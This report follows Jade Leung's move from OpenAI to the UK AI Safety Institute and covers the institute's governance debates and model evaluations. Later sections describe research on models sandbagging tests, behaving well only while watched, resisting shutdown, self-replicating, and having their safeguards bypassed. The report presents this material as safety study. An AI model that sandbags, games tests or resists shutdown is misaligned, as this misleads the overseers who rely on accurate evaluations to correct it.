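# Jade Leung's move from OpenAI to the UK government's AI safety body

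## Leung's work and views before government, and the Taskforce she joined

Jade Leung works on AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In October 2023 she left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for a small UK government team that became the AI Safety Institute within weeks. She later served as the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. Her move is of interest because the government wanted to check a few companies' products, and those companies' own staff had much of the knowledge it needed.

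### The Taskforce in September 2023

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, and on 7 September the team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the team's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth described its mission as building a research team inside government that could assess the risks of such models, for example that better programming skills might increase cyber threats. He argued that a neutral body had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

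When Hogarth arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the Taskforce, had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join and had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth put the team's combined experience at more than 50 years, though this is a crude measure because it ignores what people did in those years. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, was to be research director, and other researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profit groups working on AI safety. The advisory board included AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and security officials such as the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

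### From Oxford to OpenAI

Most of the recruits Hogarth named in September were machine-learning researchers, but Leung's doctorate, which she completed at Oxford in 2019, was in international relations. By then she had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at that time part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and become its first head of research and partnerships, according to short biographies from GovAI and the OECD, both titled *Jade Leung*.

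In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung*, she described governance as including government regulation, reputation, flows of money and talent, and the choices of companies, researchers and journalists, all of which shape how AI develops. She wanted to identify whose decision a piece of research might change. She divided the decision-makers roughly into those who build the technology and those who set the conditions around it, and she later worked for both groups.

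Leung joined OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser and became its governance lead in 2022. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, which Hogarth issued on 30 October 2023, she led the company's work on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. She focused on the regulation of frontier AI, international governance, and safety protocols for future models.

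### The thesis: states, firms and researchers

Hogarth also urged readers of that report to read Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). In it she asked whether the history of earlier technologies can help predict the politics of AI. She chose technologies she called strategic and general-purpose, meaning that they have uses across the economy, may create vast economic value, and can substantially affect national security.

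Three actors compete over a technology of this kind. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers, by which Leung meant those in universities and non-profit institutes, want to pursue their research. How far each gets its way depends on research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern. Any of these may be a resource for one actor and a constraint on another, and the balance shifts as the technology matures:

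| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Resource, weakening | Resource, growing | Constraint, unchanged |
| Ability to innovate | Resource, weakening | Resource, growing | Resource, weakening |
| Law | Resource, growing | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing |
| Public concern | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing | Resource, unchanged |

The shift takes place over three phases. At first the government pays for research whose commercial value is too uncertain for private investors. Then products appear, private investors take over the funding, and the armed forces become interested. In the last phase a few firms dominate the market and clash more with the state, typically after an accident or misuse alarms the public and gives lawmakers a reason to act. The state depends heavily on these firms because it cannot build what they build, but it is also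 trying to stop them from spreading their technology to its adversaries.

Leung compared this model with the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. In all three, as the model predicted, the state came to depend more on commercial products and tried harder to control their spread. In cryptography, for example, the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, lobbied covertly for weaker encryption standards and pressed researchers to retract papers. The model also predicted that firms would face a public backlash for working with the state, but this happened only in cryptography, after Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance. Researchers were also expected to clash with firms over ethics, and did so only in biotechnology, where they fell out over patents.

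She traced these misses to three things the model had left out: whether a technology begins in defence or in civilian life, whether the state is an essential customer, and how exposed a firm is to public criticism. The additions are plausible, but she had only three cases, all from one country. She had also built the model partly on what she called general intuition and then refined it using the same cases, so its good fit with them is weaker evidence than if she had fixed the model first.

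In Leung's account, AI began as a civilian technology and entered its commercial phase in 2013. She expected the law to constrain AI firms more tightly, and the government to press them harder to serve national defence and extend its control through tools such as export controls. She thought some firms would refuse defence work on ethical grounds, while others would take it with little trouble. She also expected researchers to lose political influence. This went against the mood of the time. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to process drone footage, and Google had decided not to renew its contract.

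The thesis gives one way to understand the Taskforce. In Leung's model, a state's technical ability falls behind that of firms as a technology matures. She wrote that the US government had never built technical ability in AI comparable to that of firms. Through the Taskforce, the UK was now trying to acquire some of this ability, for testing models if not for making them. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, had discussed the thesis with her for more than two hours on his podcast, in the episode *Jade Leung* (2021).

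### The case for companies taking the lead

In 2018, Leung argued that companies, not governments, should take the first steps in AI governance. She was speaking at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and the transcript is titled *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019).

She began by accepting the usual case for states, that they alone have legitimate political authority and can pass laws, and that their job is to provide public goods nobody else will. But she doubted that they had the capacity to lead on AI. Its problems extend across borders, where a state mostly has no powers. Laws are written as if a technology were fixed, when it keeps changing. Governments also lacked the expertise to deal with uncertainty, so they tended either to impose restrictions early out of fear or to act late and do too little. AI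 companies had the experts, saw developments as they happened, and already operated across the world.

Leung assumed only that companies look after their profits, and argued that this gave them reason to take part in governance. A company that stays out may end up with costly rules, as American biotechnology firms did with product bans and export controls. Public anger can lose it customers and staff, and it needs stable societies in which to do business. Leung also cited precedents for companies' involvement. DNA synthesis companies began screening orders for malicious uses some years before the practice became US policy, and IBM was among the firms whose early work shaped American encryption standards.

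Leung argued that companies should lead but could not do the whole job, because they cannot pass laws, their interests sometimes diverge from the public's, and an outside body is often needed to check that they keep their promises. She wanted a system that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable". When a questioner objected that AI companies are not democratic institutions, she replied that one might trade away some democracy for speed and better design. She admitted that she did not know what recourse the public would have if the companies went wrong.

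This is a serious gap, and her own historical research makes it more serious. In the talk, she relies on public pressure to keep companies honest, but in her thesis she found only weak evidence that such pressure works across an industry. It reaches the well-known firms. In the cryptography case, Apple and Google publicly refused to hand user data to the National Security Agency, while less visible service providers and infrastructure operators cooperated.

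The talk and the thesis are otherwise compatible, since the talk concerns who should act first and the thesis concerns what is likely to happen later. By July 2019, however, Leung had doubts about how much attention her own field gave to companies. She told the Future of Life Institute that people in the field had good reasons to engage with private AI labs, but were also drawn to them because they were familiar and less messy than governments. She said that relying on so few organisations was probably not a great strategy. She was unsure what to recommend instead, and was not keen on sending people to every discussion at the United Nations.

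### Regulation and testing: two papers from 2023

Four years later Leung co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which argued for government intervention. It concluded that self-regulation was an important first step but would probably not be enough for frontier AI. The paper has 24 authors, from companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm, and a note on its first page says that they do not necessarily endorse every claim, so it cannot be read as a statement of Leung's own position. She was, though, one of the six lead authors and had a significant part in writing the paper and setting its direction.

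The group defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knew what a given model was able to do. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

They argued for special rules because of three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can emerge without warning. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. The third difficulty is that models spread, for which they cited LLaMA, a language model Meta announced in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but within a week users had posted them on several websites.

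Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks in response:

- Lasting processes for writing and revising safety standards, with AI researchers, ethics and safety specialists, academics and consumer representatives taking part.
- Ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as registration, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Means of making companies comply, from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority with the power to impose fines and, for the riskiest work, licences.

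To get a licence to deploy a model, a company would first have to show that it had met the safety standards, much as drug makers must before a new drug is approved. The authors thought a licence to develop a model might be necessary too, because models can be stolen before release and companies often use them internally first. They also cautioned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified. Three of the six lead authors, including Leung, worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, companies that such a scheme would cover. A costly licence can protect large firms from smaller competitors, and requiring one only for the most dangerous work only partly addresses that concern.

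Standards and licences both require a way to tell which models are dangerous, and the group acknowledged that no robust and comprehensive set of tests existed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had addressed this problem two months earlier. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The paper focused on risks of damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Leung was one of its 21 authors, many of them at Google DeepMind, and in February 2023 she had helped to organise a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities.

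The paper distinguishes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which measure its tendency to cause harm. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, meaning that a model can escape its local environment and obtain the computing power to run further copies. Alignment evaluations test, for instance, whether a model pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it, or resists being shut down. A model that can break into computer networks has a dangerous capability even if it never does so unprompted, because a criminal might use it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own tendencies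 are bad. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about its behaviour.

That assurance is harder to obtain. A chatbot's answer that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of how it would act if it could really prevent a shutdown, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasts. Capability tests can also miss things. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A worrying result is therefore more informative than a reassuring one, and the authors warned that too much faith in evaluations could give companies a false sense of security and lead them to release risky models.

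They wanted developers to test their own models, since nobody else has the same access and background knowledge, but they also called for testing by outside researchers and independent auditors. Because the supply of auditors was underdeveloped, they advised governments to invest in it. In June 2023, a month after the paper appeared, several large AI companies promised the UK government early and deeper access to their models through the Taskforce. The Taskforce then had to find people who could use that access.

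## The October 2023 hire and what it showed about recruiting from AI companies

Hogarth announced Leung's recruitment in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report on 30 October 2023, two days before the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He also introduced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating the social harms of frontier models. Chowdhury had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team before co-founding and running Humane Intelligence. Earlier in 2023 she had helped lead a large public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, where people tried to make AI models misbehave. Hogarth wrote that Chowdhury would work on safety infrastructure and on evaluating AI's effects on society. He praised Leung's expertise in safety protocols and governance, but did not say what she would do.

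### The date of her title

He also did not give Leung a job title. TIME's profile *Jade Leung* (2024) reports that she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become chief technology officer of the new AI Safety Institute, and later press accounts give the same date. Government documents point to May 2024 for her appointment as chief technology officer. In the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote that the institute had appointed Leung, "who joined us in October last year", to that post. Buckley's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates that report to 20 May.

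Hogarth describes her arrival and her appointment as separate events. The institute also barely existed in October 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on 26 October, and the government confirmed at the summit the following week that the Taskforce would become the institute. TIME has probably treated her arrival and her appointment as one event.

Leung's title in the months between is unclear. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* covered the October announcement and gave her no title. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report, called her a "safety protocols pioneer" and listed her with the three research directors as someone applicants could work with, but also gave no title. She may have had one that the government did not publish. In the same report, Hogarth recalled announcing Chowdhury as a research director in October,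 but the October text does not mention that title either.

### Pay and mission

Hogarth said the hardest part of building the Taskforce was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Pay for machine-learning researchers had risen steeply, and AI companies could also offer prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. The team would be the first of its kind inside a G7 government. In September he had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that people he wanted to hire could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

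TIME reported that Leung took a big pay cut but gave no figures, and the government does not appear to have published her salary. The institute's job adverts give a rough idea of what it paid technical staff. One AI Safety Institute advert from about May 2024 offered £85,000 to £135,000 for posts lasting 12 to 24 months, about half of it base salary and the rest an allowance. A 2026 advert, *Research Engineer*, put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital jobs. So the government competed on pay to some extent. If Hogarth's ratio applied to the 2024 posts, rival offers would have been roughly £850,000 to £1.35 million, though he was answering a question in a hearing and may have been speaking loosely.

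Leung told TIME that the move was worth it because it gave her a chance to influence how AI is governed. She argued that the decisions should be made by a "public interest body that is genuinely representing people", which by definition had to be outside the organisations developing the models. A few months later, in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), she said that there were not really any legitimate sources of such decisions apart from governments.

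In 2018 she had wanted companies to lead, partly because governments lacked expertise, which she could help supply by joining the Taskforce. But her emphasis had changed a good deal, from being willing to consider giving up some democracy to putting public representation first by 2024. She gave this explanation about a year after the move, when she was speaking for the institute, so it is weaker evidence of her motives in 2023 than a statement from that time would be.

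### Counting years of experience

The Taskforce tracked its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. Hogarth introduced the measure tentatively in September 2023, writing "if this is our metric for state capacity". By February 2024 he was calling it the institute's core performance indicator. The figures below come from the progress reports and Hogarth's evidence to the Lords.

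| | Researchers | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | 10 | More than 50 |
| 30 October 2023 | Not given | 150 |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Not given |

A department that started with a single specialist had found 23 technical researchers within eight months, while companies were bidding heavily for the same people. The recruits also seem to have been experienced. Dividing their total years of experience by the number of researchers gives an average of about five years in September and about seven at the start of 2024, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same people.

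The total years of experience are a poor measure of what the team could do. Hogarth did not define frontier AI experience, so it is unclear whether Leung's years in governance counted, or whether someone who kept a university post, as Yarin Gal did, counted in full. Ten people with five years each produce the same total as two people with 25 years each, but they can do different work. Experience from before large language models may also be of limited use in testing them. In October, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had tripled the capacity of its research team, which is true only if capacity is proportional to total years of experience.

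The total then grew much more slowly, from 150 years in November to 168 in January. The institute was also losing people, and Hogarth said it was consolidating the team, so the slowdown need not mean that it was failing. The fourth progress report, in May, gave the number of researchers but no total of years. By then the institute had more direct evidence, including Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations, and results from tests of publicly available models.

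Hiring more experts also did not guarantee that the institute could test more unreleased models. Hogarth reported in February that pre-deployment testing had begun, but Politico reported in April that the institute had not yet been able to do much of it, despite the agreements companies had made at Bletchley.

### The other senior recruits

Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth announced as a research director in February 2024, was closer than Leung to the Taskforce's original idea of a recruit. He had led a safety team at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on making very capable AI systems act as humans intend. He is best known for proposing debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge assess claims that the judge would find hard to check alone. According to Hogarth, a potential recruit had doubted in July 2023 that the Taskforce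 would ever hire someone like Irving. Irving argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination is important and under-resourced, and wrote that people considering a similar move often asked him about his decision.

Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became a research director at the same time, in charge of work on societal impacts. Chowdhury had been due to work on this subject, but her planned role had ended. Hogarth wrote that he and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could continue her other projects. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, called her departure a notable loss in its summary, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had helped set up the Taskforce, also returned to academic work after six months.

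By February, the four people Hogarth highlighted to applicants were Leung and Irving, who came from AI companies, and Gal and Summerfield, who came from Oxford. Leung was the only one whose main field was governance. Her hire was not typical of the Taskforce's recruitment, and the institute was not made up only of people from companies. The university and company groups also overlapped, since Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind from its early days as a start-up.

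### Why government wanted insiders

Hogarth made his fullest case for such hires to the Lords committee on 12 September 2023. He compared AI with human fertilisation, which the UK had learned to regulate after an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. He said universities had enough expertise in that field for the state to understand the technology and decide on limits. In AI, leading academics had moved to companies for money and computing power, and the companies now led the field. The companies did publish safety assessments, and Hogarth called the one OpenAI released with GPT-4 an earnest effort, but he repeated that companies should not be left to mark their own homework.

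Hogarth said that to judge how much a model could help a hacker, the government needed people who knew how to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and extend its abilities. A tester who cannot bring out a model's full abilities will underestimate the danger. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, supported the approach. She told the committee that most of the leading work was happening in company laboratories, and that she knew from her own time in government how hard it was to find people there who understood such issues.

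This argument applies most directly to researchers such as Irving, while Leung was valuable for a different reason. She had worked on safety protocols for OpenAI's future models, so she presumably knew how a company decides whether a model is ready for release and where an outside test could affect that decision. Few civil servants could have learned this from published documents. Such knowledge also worries critics, because someone who has absorbed a company's way of making decisions may come to see it as the natural one.

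### The risk of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to oversee. On the day Hogarth announced Leung's hire, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, into the ties of people connected with the Taskforce. The Citizens pointed out that DeepMind's founders had invested in the company Matt Clifford co-founded, that Google had given millions of dollars to Yoshua Bengio's research institute, and that Paul Christiano, another member of the advisory board, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. It also criticised links with effective altruism. It argued that focusing on future dangers suited large technology companies because it drew attention away from harm their products were already doing and could help keep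 competitors out.

The article did not mention Leung. It documented connections but did not identify any decision they had changed. The connections show that the government could not have avoided the problem by hiring only academics. Even Neil Lawrence, who warned the Lords committee of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", was the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. Lawrence was talking about large companies' interest in keeping AI models closed to outsiders, and he told the same hearing that he was very supportive of approaches like the Taskforce.

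Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, made a different complaint. She noted that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and told Hogarth that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. He replied that the Taskforce was only 11 weeks old, that it had brought in national security experts and a family doctor, and that the most urgent risks had to come first. Hiring Chowdhury and Leung the following month broadened the team somewhat. Chowdhury's early exit weakened Hogarth's answer, although Summerfield's appointment kept societal impacts on the institute's agenda.

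The committee concluded in its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords, 2024), that the risk of capture was "real and growing". It said capture could happen through lobbying, or because officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a small group of private experts. Either could lead to rules that favour a few firms, for example by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had a commercial interest because it invests in technology start-ups, had warned against a "government-protected cartel". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had raised similar fears.

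Recruiting from AI companies can reduce the government's dependence on private experts, because an official who understands the technology has less need to take a company's word for it. But she may also share the company's assumptions about which dangers matter and which solutions are reasonable. The Lords said the government should encourage links with industry rather than stop hiring such people, but should add safeguards, such as measuring how new policies affect competition, having outsiders challenge them, training officials, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation.

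On the evidence from 2023, the Taskforce was focused on extreme risks before Leung arrived, so her hire cannot explain that focus. By 7 September, weeks before she joined, the team had taken the name Frontier AI Taskforce and set its priorities in security. She was more likely hired because of that focus. The institute also had no power to license models or write binding rules, so it could not itself shut competitors out of the market. But it could choose what to test and what to publish, and habits of thought from AI companies could influence both choices.

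### Rules on interests

Every Taskforce appointment came under the department's ordinary policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone who left would be subject to the government's business appointment rules, which cover officials' later jobs. Sarah Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, confirmed this in a letter to Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords committee. Munby had also agreed specific measures with Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, but would not publish the agreement because it was commercially sensitive.

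The committee found the government's approach reassuringly serious and saw no suggestion that Hogarth's investments had affected policy. But it asked for more openness about senior AI roles, including a public statement within six months of an appointment confirming that the agreed measures were in place. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (updated February 2025), Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and two other companies within the Taskforce's scope, at prices fixed as of June 2023 so that he would not gain from later events. He arranged to make no personal gain from his stake in a fourth, Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests.

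That register covers only the chair. The government told the committee in May 2024 that everyone joining the institute's Research Unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department would then manage. Baroness Stowell answered that protection against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*. She warned that even an unfounded impression that officials and technology leaders were close could do lasting damage to public trust.

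Her objection is strong because a declaration of interests can disclose shares in a former employer but can't show whether someone still tends to see problems as that employer does. None of these critics accused Leung of favouring OpenAI, and there is no evidence that she did. But without a published statement about her interests, the public had to trust that the department had managed any conflict.

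The government also had a reason to please AI companies regardless of whom it hired, because it relied on them for voluntary access to their models. TIME reported that in the summer of 2023, before Leung arrived, officials asked for the models' weights and the companies refused. The government dropped the request after finding that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them and risking existing access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Officials with no industry experience would have been just as dependent on the companies, and less able to tell which access was worth pressing for.

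## The chief technology officer's responsibilities, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Institute's May 2024 progress report covered Leung's appointment as chief technology officer in one sentence. It listed her in the research leadership with the three research directors but did not describe her job.

### The duties of the post

Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME's 2024 profile of Leung that her role was largely to build the institute into a body that could do first-rate safety research. She recruited staff, but her key responsibility was designing and overseeing evaluations of whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The institute was also developing tests, which Perrigo called more speculative, of whether an AI system could escape its designers' control.

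The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and with helping to build its technical research capability and programme of work. Its description of her role matches Perrigo's, but as a tribute issued when she was about to leave the post, it is weak evidence of how well she did the job.

Neither account shows how Leung and the research directors divided the work, including whether the directors reported to her, who chose which models to test, or who decided what to publish. She did not run the whole institute. Its interim director in May 2026 was Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI officer at GCHQ, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). From August 2025 Leung was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office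 described both roles as full-time, so she presumably had less time for daily technical work.

She also represented the institute abroad, meeting government leaders in Australia in 2025. Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. She told the New York Times that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond. In 2018 the slowness of governments had been one of her reasons for wanting companies to lead.

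### The team and its software

In February 2024 Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees in total, and the AI Security Institute now says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff. The two figures are hard to compare because they count different groups and the website's is undated, but the technical team has about tripled since May 2024, when it had about 30 researchers.

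The New York Times reported that the institute had £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get about $10 million in 2026. The newspaper gave no period for the British figure, so the gap in annual spending is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

Inspect, the evaluation software the institute released in May 2024, handles the steps most tests share, such as giving a model a set of tasks and scoring its answers, so that new groups of testers don't have to write this code themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, and would like it to become the industry standard. Inspect is also one of the institute's less vulnerable achievements,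 because anyone can run it on a publicly available model without asking a company for early access.

### What the institute tested

Hogarth set out four areas of testing in February 2024:

- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it meaningfully easier to cause harm, with the work limited at first to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons.
- **Safeguards:** how well a company's protections hold, for example training a model to refuse dangerous requests.
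- **Autonomous systems:** whether a model acting with little supervision could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models.
- **Societal impacts:** how AI affects individuals and society, including which tasks people use it for.

The institute's first published results, from tests of publicly available models in April 2024, did not cover societal impacts. Some models could supply knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses, though they struggled in other domains. Even basic techniques could bypass their safeguards.

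The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cybercrime, and would not work on bias or free speech. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still covers all four of the original areas and treats loss of control as a separate subject. The institute's work on societal impacts included a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. The range of subjects in the report does not show whether money or staff moved from one subject to another.

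### How a test works

Testers begin with a risk, for example that a chatbot could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. They then write tasks that require the skills the model would have to supply. For its main tests of scientific knowledge, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and as many in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques.

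For comparison, people with PhDs or equivalent experience also answered the questions. They averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, because the institute had deliberately made the questions difficult. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than these people in biology, or about 61% of the marks. Testers usually give a model each task ten times, since its answers vary. In some tests other language models mark the answers, which is cheap but introduces their mistakes, and the institute says it is still working on how to check their marking.

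Some tests require the model to act, for example to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. For these, testers build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and helps it divide up a problem. The institute raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points after two weeks' work on a scaffold. The improved version also needed about 13% as much text processing to reach a 25% success rate. A score therefore depends partly on the testers' skill, and a more persistent attacker might get more out of the same model. This supports Hogarth's case for hiring people who had worked on such models.

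Testing people can come closer to measuring actual danger. In one study, the institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for a procedure involving viruses, some using a frontier model and others using only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the model group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the model group did. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out.

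### A worked example

Suppose the institute has a suite of 100 cyber tasks and gives two models one attempt at each. The earlier model solves nine and the later one solves 50. If the tasks are a random sample of all the similar tasks the testers could have written, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within roughly two standard errors of the measured rate.

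| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9% | 50% |
| Standard error | 2.9 points | 5 points |
| Approximate 95% range | 3% to 15% | 40% to 60% |

The rise of 41 points has a standard error of about 5.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. That standard error treats the two results as independent, but both models faced the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would usually give a more precise estimate.

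Ten attempts at each task would show how consistently the model performs on these 100 tasks, but would not make the test ten times as informative, because there would still be only 100 tasks. If the suite contained too many puzzles of a kind that is easy for language models, repeating them would not correct that imbalance.

The later model's 50% could also mean either that it solves the same 50 tasks every time and never the rest, or that it has an even chance on each task. An attacker who can try each task five times would solve only half the tasks in the first case, but about 97% in the second. A real attack may also need many successes in a row. With an even chance at each of ten steps and no retries, the attack would work about once in a thousand attempts.

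Even a precise score would leave out much of what determines harm. A test task may lack the staff who watch for intruders on a real network. The score also does not measure whether criminals can get the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, or how much they could already do without it. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses first.

### Results up to 2026

The figures in the example resemble a real result. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and the best could complete half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, those suited to a person with less than a year's experience. The rate for late 2023 was 9% according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and under 9% in the full report. Other scores also rose steeply:

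| Test | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified tasks related to self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Defeating one model's protections against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes, while defeating those of another model released six months later took more than seven hours. That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the institute found much weaker protection in some other recent systems and against other kinds of misuse.

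The institute also studied sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Models could do this when told to, and its methods for detecting sandbagging became less accurate when a larger model was given a more complex task. The institute had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would be hard to detect.

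The report did not compare named models or companies, and the institute withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Both choices are defensible, but readers cannot tell which companies had the weak safeguards, and outside researchers cannot repeat the most sensitive tests. Before the report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It still kept much of its research private in May 2026, according to the New York Times.

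By May 2026, some of the 2025 results were out of date. In the December report, models had rarely got beyond the first stage of a simulated attack on a computer network. The institute had since found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled person would usually need. The two exercises may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so comparing them does not give an exact rate of progress.

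In 2026 the institute also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testing and protecting closed models only delays misuse.

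### Access to unreleased models

The institute needs a company's consent to test a model before its release. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The institute had tested one frontier model before deployment by the March 2024 Budget, and by September it had completed two such tests, one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

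Leung described the institute to Perrigo as "the best single place that you could go to" for evaluations across a range of frontier risks. She seemed to be presenting it as a service to companies, which it could not order to take part. The institute told companies about the weaknesses it found so that they could fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens. Companies decided how much to reveal, and the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers received no information about how companies trained their leading models.

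This arrangement seemed to be working well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

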